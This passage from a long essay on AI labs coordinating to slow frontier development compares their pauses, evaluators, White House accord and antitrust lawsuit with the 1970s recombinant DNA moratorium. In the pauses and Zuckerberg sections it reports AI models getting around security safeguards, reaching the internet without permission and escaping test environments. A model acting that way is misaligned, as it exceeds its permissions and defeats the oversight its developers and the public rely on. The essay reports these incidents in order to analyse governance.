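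Employees have other advantages as a restraint network. They do the work, so they know when a training run has started or a test has been skipped. Many have friends at rival companies and may want jobs there later, which gives them a reason to care what those friends think. Much of the skill in training large models is probably tacit, like the skill of building a laser, so experienced people are hard to replace. Employees can also turn down large sums. When competitors offered Anthropic's employees between $100 million and $500 million in the summer of 2025, most refused, and Amodei told investors that only two had gone to Meta.

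In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (Reece, 2026) quotes the letter's argument that the government's strategy would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". This is Coleman's point about closure. The letter showed that employees could organise across companies within days, but OpenAI still signed its deal with the Pentagon, and Google soon did the same.

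Employees give up much less by signing a letter than by resigning. Their most effective threat of mass resignation came in 2023, when OpenAI's staff used it to get Altman reinstated. The proposed merger with Anthropic infuriated many of the staff. The loyalty that kept Anthropic's employees from going to Meta also keeps them building models that compete with OpenAI's. Friendships across companies are likely to be weaker than that loyalty, especially when a stock market listing is about to make many employees rich.

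People who object strongly also tend to leave. The group that wanted a veto over OpenAI's products left for another company in 2020, and more safety researchers have left since. Altman explained the departures by saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work (The Decoder, *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*). Each departure creates a tie between two companies, but it also removes a dissenter from the one that may need restraining. Altman told OpenAI's remaining employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that," when they raised concerns about military use.

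Some of those who leave now try to influence their former colleagues. Fortune (2026) reported in September that employees were breaking ranks and asking people they had worked with whether they still wanted to work on a technology that could cause a catastrophe. This resembles Robert Pollack's telephone call to Paul Berg in 1971. Berg, however, ran his own laboratory and could postpone the experiment himself. An engineer persuaded by a friend can refuse to work on a model or resign, but the company will finish it unless many others do the same.

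Employees are therefore better placed than the chief executives to notice a breach and to make a colleague ashamed of it, but they cannot make promises for their company. They could pass on what they hear from friends at other companies, including reassuring news that a rival is keeping its word. In November 2022, though, Altman heard that Anthropic had a chatbot, and he told his staff to hurry.

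## What the laboratory heads agreed in 2026 and what enforces it

By the autumn of 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both saying that AI should advance more slowly. Saying so in public required no sacrifice. Both companies also paused some of their own work, which delayed it, though a company can end such a pause whenever it likes. Both promised to give access to outside evaluators, who could check what a company does. They came closest to binding one another with an accord that carried no penalties.

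| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| July | 1,171 employees ask the US government to help build the means of pacing AI | Public agreement |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace and promises access for evaluators; Altman promises the same | Public agreement, access |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirms that it has been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks | Talks |
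| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of most of its capable models, then cancels a release | Pause alone |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Joint promise without penalties |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a six-week training delay; Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence | Pause alone, public agreement |
| 3 December | The six companies accept dates for auditors and internal controls | Joint promise without penalties |

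### Agreement in public

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came mainly from employees, though Amodei signed it too. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, his counterpart at Meta. They asked the US government, not their employers, to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing down but did not yet call for a slowdown.

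John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, meaning that people share this belief and know that others share it. A researcher who keeps quiet because colleagues seem unworried, as in David's model of scientific opinion, could now count the names on the statement to see how many others share the concern.

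Support was uneven across companies. The GitHub user akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) contains a copy of the list saved on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, leaving 18 from all other companies, including Musk's xAI. In total, 267 people signed anonymously, so their colleagues cannot hold them to what they signed.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman agreed, and Musk replied "Dario is right". Hassabis also supported the proposal, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google Discuss Joint AI Safety Standards* (2026). But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

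The day before, an interviewer had asked Altman why he didn't meet with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to work out a plan. Altman said he thought that would happen. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, wrote that it was unclear whether a pact would stop some work completely or only slow it, and how anyone would monitor the parties.

Such statements are weak evidence of restraint, because a chief executive can make one and carry on as before, but employees can quote them. Altman also said in the interview that he did not think the industry could "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on safety, and his staff can remind him of that before the next large training run.

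### Pauses by one company at a time

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. The company later said that the pause had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release its newest model, Astra 6.1, which had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests (Digital Journal, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, 2026).

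Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January as a precaution. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. He said that no incident had prompted it, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with security by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

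In The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead, the delay uses up nearly half its lead. He also thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks is about a tenth to a quarter of a lead that size.

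Google had not promised to wait and did not pause. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). All four came out before Anthropic announced its delay, so Google was not taking advantage of the announcement.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though safety work can continue. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days from every frontier company. The 14 days may reflect roughly how long he thinks Anthropic can wait if its competitors don't, but he expects the period to get longer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he describes his company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

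Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose 16 per cent on the day the delay was announced, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The company also disclosed a finding about encryption that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

The two companies' pauses show that a laboratory head can choose restraint. But neither company had to trust a rival to pause, so the pauses are poor evidence that personal ties made restraint possible.

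### What embedded evaluators could see

Admitting embedded evaluators was the one step in the September essay that Anthropic could take immediately. These are outside experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Amodei gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he promised the evaluators desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. They could also publish their conclusions without editorial control by Anthropic, which could remove sensitive information but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

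An engineer may hear from a friend at a rival company that a large training run has started, but the friend may see only one team's work and may be breaking a contract by talking. Evaluators could examine the records directly. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. They would look at how models are trained as well as at finished models, so they could discover that a paused run had restarted, or that a new model had helped design its successor during the waiting period.

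Reporting would also be their job, so they could not leave it to somebody else, as some of He Jiankui's confidants may have done.

Evaluators can also give rivals credible evidence that a company is not cheating, and that evidence is stronger when the company gives them more access. The suspicious head in the earlier example puts the chance that a rival is cheating at 40 per cent. If evaluators would catch a cheat 80 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse an honest company 5 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers that estimate to about 12 per cent. If limited access means they would catch a cheat only 30 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers it only to about 33 per cent. These figures are invented for illustration.

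The companies seem to have given evaluators less access than they promised. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they are letting evaluators in but not treating them fully like employees, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. This will be hard to fix, since the details of a training run that evaluators most need to see are also the ones competitors would most like to know.

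Musk suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models before release (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). A competitor would search hard for faults but would also have a reason to exaggerate them, and the company being tested would have even more reason to hide its methods.

### The planned regulator and the White House accord

Talks about common rules began before Amodei's essay. In July Hassabis proposed a US standards body to test advanced models before deployment. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Industry would fund the new body and the government would supervise it. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, this proposal led to talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had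 been working with the other two on safety for several weeks (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) relays a report that the White House had drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but that work on it stopped after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly objected. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry first. The companies then planned to set up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

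This body was to set guidelines for reporting incidents and decide who was qualified to audit a laboratory. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that it would also have defined how the companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. That would have made broken commitments easier to detect, because nobody can tell whether a company has broken a vague promise to be careful. The reported tasks did not include punishing anyone. A person who had worked with an earlier industry group doubted that the new one would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears by founding an organisation.

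The companies made their next joint commitments through the White House instead, and these do not establish the planned body. On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is not legally binding, imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and names no auditors.

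On 3 December officials met the companies again and set dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put its controls in place. Among other things, the controls are meant to stop models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
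- By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day it "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates make some breaches easy to spot, because in January anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is thorough. The company chooses the auditor, and the reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals may never see them. A company could use embedded evaluators who publish their findings, but the accord does not require it to.

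The accord does not commit companies to slowing down. A company could hire its auditor on time, satisfy its board, and start a larger training run the same day without breaking the agreement.

A promise about pace would need a measure that all the companies accept. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". UA.News reports that a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before moving to the next level of capability, starting with whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggested tracking capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The phage group solved a similar problem in 1944 by agreeing to study the same seven viruses. OpenAI did not say what should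 happen to a company that exceeds a limit.

### What a defector would lose

A company that ignored the accord might annoy the president and invite a stricter law, but nobody could fine it. The other laboratory heads have little goodwill left to withdraw from one another, as the quarrels over OpenAI showed. Recruits and customers may have more power. In a passage thezvi quotes, Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

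This kind of pressure can work between people who dislike each other, because it depends on the rival's need for recruits rather than on friendship. But thezvi suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to fit in, which would lead its rivals to overestimate how much recruits care. Recruits also have to learn of a breach before they can react to it.

Suppose again that breaking a promise is worth $10 billion to a company, and that the company would lose $15 billion in staff and customers if the breach became known. With an even chance of discovery, the expected loss is $7.5 billion, so the breach pays. If evaluators raised the chance to 90 per cent, the expected loss would be $13.5 billion and the breach would no longer be profitable. The $15 billion is a guess, and it may be too high because employees who own shares would also profit from the breach.

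### Zuckerberg, Huang and the companies outside

Zuckerberg argues, in Fladgate's summary, that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating. He reportedly phoned Trump in the summer to advise against a standards body. Yet he signed the accord and called it "a significant positive step" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). One likely reason is that the accord leaves each company in charge of its own controls and pace.

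He is right that a company whose agents attack its customers will lose business. But those incentives did not stop models from escaping their test environments at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, as all four companies had to confirm in September. A company also bears only part of the harm when its agents damage someone else, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Opinion within Meta is also divided, since Zhao and about 60 colleagues signed the July statement.

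Huang does not accept that the industry needs to slow down. UA.News points out that Nvidia profits from building AI infrastructure, and that fewer new models would mean fewer orders. He may still be right, but his financial interest is a reason to treat his opinion with caution. Nvidia's actions also matter, because it could sell chips to any company that carried on during a pause.

The accord's signatories do not include Suleyman's Microsoft, Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence or any Chinese developer. The further behind an outsider is, the less it matters to a pause. If the companies that pause are three months ahead and stop completely, they have about 13 weeks before an outsider working at its usual speed catches up. Two six-week pauses would use almost all of that time, while a lead of six to twelve months would allow four to eight such pauses. A short pause can therefore be useful even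 if some able companies refuse to join, but each pause leaves less time for the next.

### Whether only law can bind everyone

Amodei concluded on 30 November that only a law can make all the companies comply. His reason, according to Diario TI, is that a single company outside the rules could endanger the public. He wants safety rules for frontier AI to be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines. Under his proposals, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and all of them would have to admit embedded evaluators. Regulators could block a training run or a release.

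In the earlier inequality *p* × *L* > *G*, a fine raises *L*, the loss from a breach. A regulator with the power to block a dangerous model before release can go further by removing much of *G*, the gain.

The law would still need someone able to enforce it. Amodei suggests that an agency such as CAISSI, the government's centre for evaluating advanced AI, should decide which capabilities require stronger safeguards. According to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, lacks a permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Companies may also comply formally without changing what they do. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law SB 53 but treats a different one as its real framework. An American law would not cover Chinese developers, and Amodei relies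 partly on limits to chip exports to keep them behind.

Legislation is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He later argued, in September, that companies should therefore set standards together while they wait for laws.

Voluntary agreement could make a law easier to pass. The White House had told the companies to reach a consensus before it would get involved, and in September the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said they had none. The accord created a little consensus, since all six companies accepted outside auditors in principle. They also acknowledged that it might make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company that already pays for audits would lose less from a law requiring them, and would gain if its rivals had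 to pay too. Lehane said OpenAI would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risks, and that voluntary standards should complement federal rules, not replace them.

But an agreement of this kind can also take the place of a law. The Western Journal describes the accord as an attempt to avoid heavy regulation, which was also one of the biotechnology firms' reasons for following the NIH guidelines. By December a federal safety law looked more likely than it had in the summer, which The Business Times attributes to large Democratic gains in the November elections and growing public concern about AI.

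## Whether scientific elites may govern their own hazardous research

Even if the heads of the AI companies managed to bind one another to a halt, people outside the companies could ask what right they had to decide for everyone, as critics asked the molecular biologists in 1975. An effective halt, meaning one that prevents the work it names, may still lack legitimacy. A halt is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept the decider's right to decide, even when they would have chosen differently.

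Scientific restraint can be effective without being legitimate, and vice versa. The halt on recombinant DNA research seems to have been effective, although nobody outside science had agreed to it. The later NIH guidelines had a better claim to legitimacy because a public agency issued them, yet a San Francisco laboratory broke them within a year. He Jiankui's confidants handled the matter privately and the experiment went ahead, so they achieved neither legitimacy nor effectiveness.

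### The case for leaving it to scientists

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known defence of scientific self-government. He compared scientists to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle, who work fastest if each watches the others and looks for the next piece that fits. A supervisor who told everyone which piece to try would slow them down. Polanyi argued that nobody can judge the whole of science, but each scientist can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements maintain common standards.

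Polanyi wanted to protect research from government planners, and was not discussing dangerous experiments. One of his own stories suggests a problem with applying his argument to them. In January 1945, someone on a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what practical use the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one, and the first atomic bomb exploded six months later. Polanyi told the story to show that nobody can plan research around its uses, but it also gives reason to doubt that eminent scientists will foresee dangers.

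A better defence of self-governance in hazardous research is that the people doing the work are often the first who could notice a danger, can act on it quickly, and bear much of the burden of delay themselves. Robert Pollack objected to Paul Berg's experiment five years before there were federal guidelines. In 1974 the published letter appeared only about three months after the meeting at MIT.

How quickly scientists stop can matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a type of experiment has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing a serious accident. If everyone carries on during a seven-month public inquiry, the chance of at least one accident is about 7 per cent. If scientists stop before the inquiry, the chance during those months is zero, but they lose seven months of research.

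Scientists need nobody's permission to give up their own experiments. But the biologists of 1974 and 1975 also pressed colleagues who disagreed with them to stop, and at Asilomar they set the terms for resuming the work. Resuming exposes other people to whatever risk remains, so scientists need outside consent more to lift a halt than to declare one.

When a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he had been right to speak up, he said it had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would do if he had to do it again. According to Distillations, he later took pride in Asilomar, though he admitted that the organisers had felt "like a bunch of amateurs" and had "bungled things". In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he drew a lesson that is discouraging for AI. He wrote that scientists in publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the wider public as early as possible,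 because it will be too late once companies dominate the research.

### What the people of Cambridge decided

Alex Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a social decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained later in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, and that they had made public policy in private.

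This objection assumes that people should have a say in decisions that expose them to serious danger, and that an organism that escaped from a laboratory could harm people who had never heard of the research. Defenders of Asilomar can accept both premises and reply that laypeople cannot judge the technical evidence, so a public decision would mostly reflect fear. Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon tested that claim.

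Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research. On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines for such research, the city council held a hearing that lasted until one in the morning. The mayor, Al Vellucci, enjoyed quarrelling with Harvard and had invoked Dr Frankenstein in the press. Maxine Singer and scientists from Harvard and MIT tried to explain the research, but according to Distillations, they left the city officials confused. Someone who thinks the public should stay out of such questions could cite the hearing as support.

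Later events support the opposite view. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer, a community activist and an ethicist. The board visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and staged a debate between David Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. In February 1977 the city became the first to legislate on recombinant DNA when it adopted the board's recommendations, which largely turned the NIH guidelines into local law.

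Given time, a group of mostly nonscientists came to much the same view as the experts. The evidence may have convinced them, or they may have depended so heavily on experts for information that they could hardly have concluded anything else. Either way, their work made the rules more legitimate. The NIH could enforce its guidelines only on laboratories it funded, whereas the ordinance covered all such research in the city, and residents could vote out the councillors who had passed it.

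The process took more than seven months, slightly longer than the moratorium of 1974 and 1975. The council could take part of that time because it had asked the laboratories to wait.

AI has no obvious equivalent of Cambridge, because an escaped system might harm people anywhere. Some of them have gone to court instead. Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* that on 12 November several nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company in a California state court. They want to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control, and argue that the companies have no realistic way to stop the catastrophes their own executives predict. A lawsuit gives outsiders a voice, but a judge can hardly spend months visiting laboratories, as the Cambridge board did with members who included a nun and an engineer.

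### Weapons, commerce and ethics

Several historians and sociologists think the scientists' worst mistake was to decide in advance which questions counted. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge board, wrote a history of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), and Susan Wright compared American and British policy in *Molecular Politics* (1994). Both criticised scientists for reducing a broad public issue to the accidental escape of organisms, which left weapons and industrial uses off the agenda. Wright argued that this narrow focus suited the researchers, because they could solve a containment problem by technical means and return to work.

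Janet Mertz, the student whose plan had started the debate, worried about more than safety. She feared that success might be a step towards eugenics, and the memory of Nazi experiments troubled her. The biologist Ethan Signer told television viewers in 1977 that the issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". Berg found this kind of argument exasperating and kept returning to laboratory safety.

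The narrow agenda can be defended on the grounds that the participants had only four days and containment was the subject they could contribute to. They would probably have agreed on nothing if they had also tried to settle the ethics of altering human beings. Other institutions could deal with the rest. A treaty against biological weapons, for example, came into force a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a weapons programme that used genetic engineering, but a discussion among biologists in California would hardly have prevented that.

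The critics can answer that other institutions often fail to take up what scientists set aside. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha objected to using Asilomar as a model for gene editing. The meeting focused on containment, so it had little to offer on engineered crops, which farmers would release deliberately and which later caused bitter disputes. Hurlbut has also argued that people remember Asilomar as proof that scientists should announce when a technology raises a new question, and that the law should wait for them before responding. If he is right, the way people remember the meeting has done more lasting harm than its agenda did.

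Leaving out commerce is also hard to defend, because Stanford had already applied for a patent and few participants knew. Scientists can reasonably confine a meeting to what they know best, but they should then disclose any interests that could affect their advice.

The AI companies have narrowed their agenda in a similar way. The controls and audits in the White House accord might stop a model from escaping, but they don't address who should own very capable systems, what happens to people whose jobs the systems take, or whether anyone should build them at all.

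### Self-restraint to keep regulators away, or to bring them in

Critics also suspect that scientists restrain themselves just enough to prevent stricter rules. Asilomar's participants did want to show that they could manage without the government. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, one of which proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the guidelines. Kennedy's bill would have created an 11-member commission, mostly nonscientists, to license laboratories. Berg told Congress that attempts to govern the content and methods of research would stifle creativity and discourage young scientists. Kennedy withdrew support for his bill, and none of the others became law.

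This shows that the field's leaders resisted legislation, but not that their safety rules were a pretence. Berg drafted a letter in February 1978 pointing out that more than 250 studies had found "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". The NIH relaxed its rules that year, and again in 1980. If the hazard was small, a permanent licensing commission would have been a mistake. Wright disputed how scientists had concluded that it was small. She argued that their expert meetings had focused on whether the bacteria could cause an epidemic and had paid less attention to risks for laboratory workers. Outside members might have insisted on a fuller assessment.

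In AI, critics often make the opposite charge, because companies are asking for regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Yann LeCun wrote the next month that people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

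Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made this argument more precisely in September 2026. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption from competition law want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion.

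Regulation can be a barrier to new companies because much of its cost is fixed. In a hypothetical case where audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a newcomer with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

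An exemption from competition law is harder to defend, because it would let the largest companies make agreements that the law otherwise forbids. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In his essay, Amodei had asked only for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea had already reached the Senate. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there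 was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

A warning can be true even if the person giving it has a bad motive, and a rule that benefits its sponsor may still protect the public. Capture is a poor explanation for the mandatory waiting period that Amodei wants for new models, because the delay would burden the leading companies most. Capture better explains a broad exemption, which would not burden them.

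### People outside the circle

A small group can act fast partly because it leaves people out, as Berg at first left out Stanley Cohen. The Asilomar participants came from 16 countries but were mostly American and mostly men. Junior scientists had less influence on such decisions and more to lose from them, since postponing an experiment could delay a student's thesis.

Some exclusion is justified. Physicists withheld their papers in 1940 to exclude German scientists, and few people would now say they should have consulted those scientists. Exclusion is much easier to defend for secrecy than for a moratorium, which fails if anyone able to do the work continues. A group that wants others to stop therefore has a practical as well as a moral reason to consult them.

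Smaller companies and China have both raised the objection to the AI plan. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, wrote that the rules for such an important technology should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies". China Daily, a state newspaper, called the proposed arrangement a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

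China Daily has an obvious interest in saying so, but Amodei's essay did combine slowing down with keeping China behind. His plan starts with companies in democratic countries and leaves agreement with other governments for later. That order might be sensible if China could not be trusted to keep a promise. But Chinese developers would then have to accept terms their rivals had already settled, which gives them little reason to think the terms fair.

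### The lawsuit against the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in San Francisco. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country, and ask for an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss a court finds).

The plaintiffs rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They allege that subscribers get less for their money if the products improve more slowly than they would have under competition.

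The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew their plan was legally risky. As proof of intent, they cite Altman's later statement that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and its policy chief's confirmation that talks with Anthropic and Google were already under way.

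The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down by itself, lobbies for regulation or asks Congress for an exemption, according to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This is close to Kennedy's 1975 objection, except that the plaintiffs speak as customers rather than as citizens.

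They will first have to show that there was an agreement. The law doesn't require a signed contract, but it requires some common understanding, and what happened that autumn looks little like one. Google never paused, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused at different times for their own reasons. The talks between companies might still turn out to have covered more than safety standards.

If there was an agreement, its legality depends largely on how the court classifies it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes two categories. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. Courts judge others by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. An agreement among competitors simply to produce less is illegal *per se*, and a pact to slow down could count as producing less. A court would take a very different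 view of an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

A safety motive may not help much even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a professional society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had forbidden its members to compete on price because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because it depended on the idea that competition itself was unreasonable, which is a question for Congress. The law firm Vinson & Elkins, cited in Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), calls the rule of reason a fragile basis for a pact between rivals to slow innovation.

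*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body for AI developers, comparable to a medical or bar association, could adopt an ethical rule against building unsafe systems. A court hearing an antitrust challenge might consider the reasons for such a rule if it did not directly affect price or output and if it corrected a market failure, such as customers' inability to tell whether a system is safe. The paper claims only that this argument is plausible. It would also be hard to write a rule that slowed development without affecting output.

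The companies' main public answer is that existing law allows rivals to discuss safety, the position OpenAI took before the lawsuit. Several officials agree. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said that competition law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. In 2014 the department and the FTC said much the same about sharing information on cyberattacks. The 2014 statement covers technical warnings, however, and does not settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

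None of the four companies immediately commented on the lawsuit. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI leave the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling did not decide whether anyone broke the law.

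The suit may discourage agreements even if it fails. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had already warned that the risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter laboratories from cooperation that would benefit everyone. The government has also sent the companies contradictory signals. Eleven days after the plaintiffs sued, Trump signed the voluntary accord with all four defendants but gave them no immunity.

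Secrecy would be a bad response. The signatories of 1974 published their appeal so that everyone could read and challenge it, which made the halt more effective and more legitimate. Companies that fear a lawsuit have a reason to say less in public, and outsiders would then find it harder to tell an agreement about safety from one about profits.

### How to keep the speed and add consent

Several arrangements could let a small group act first while giving the public some control. The times in the table are rough judgements.

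| Arrangement | Time before work stops | Who consents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt that ends unless a public body renews it | Days or weeks | Officials, afterwards | It lapses if they do nothing |
| A residents' review board | Months, unless work stops in the meantime | People near the laboratory | Nobody knows whom to appoint for a worldwide risk |
| Lay members on the expert committee | Weeks | A few appointed members of the public | Experts still supply most of the information |
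| Review by the Justice Department | Weeks or months | Officials who enforce competition law | They judge competition, not danger |
| Triggers set in advance | Hours or days | A public body, beforehand | They cover only dangers that somebody foresaw |

In 1978 the American government added people from outside science, including Krimsky, to the NIH's committee on recombinant DNA. The committee went on relaxing the rules, so lay members need not be hostile to research. They could also raise the questions Asilomar had left out, though a minority can easily lose the vote.

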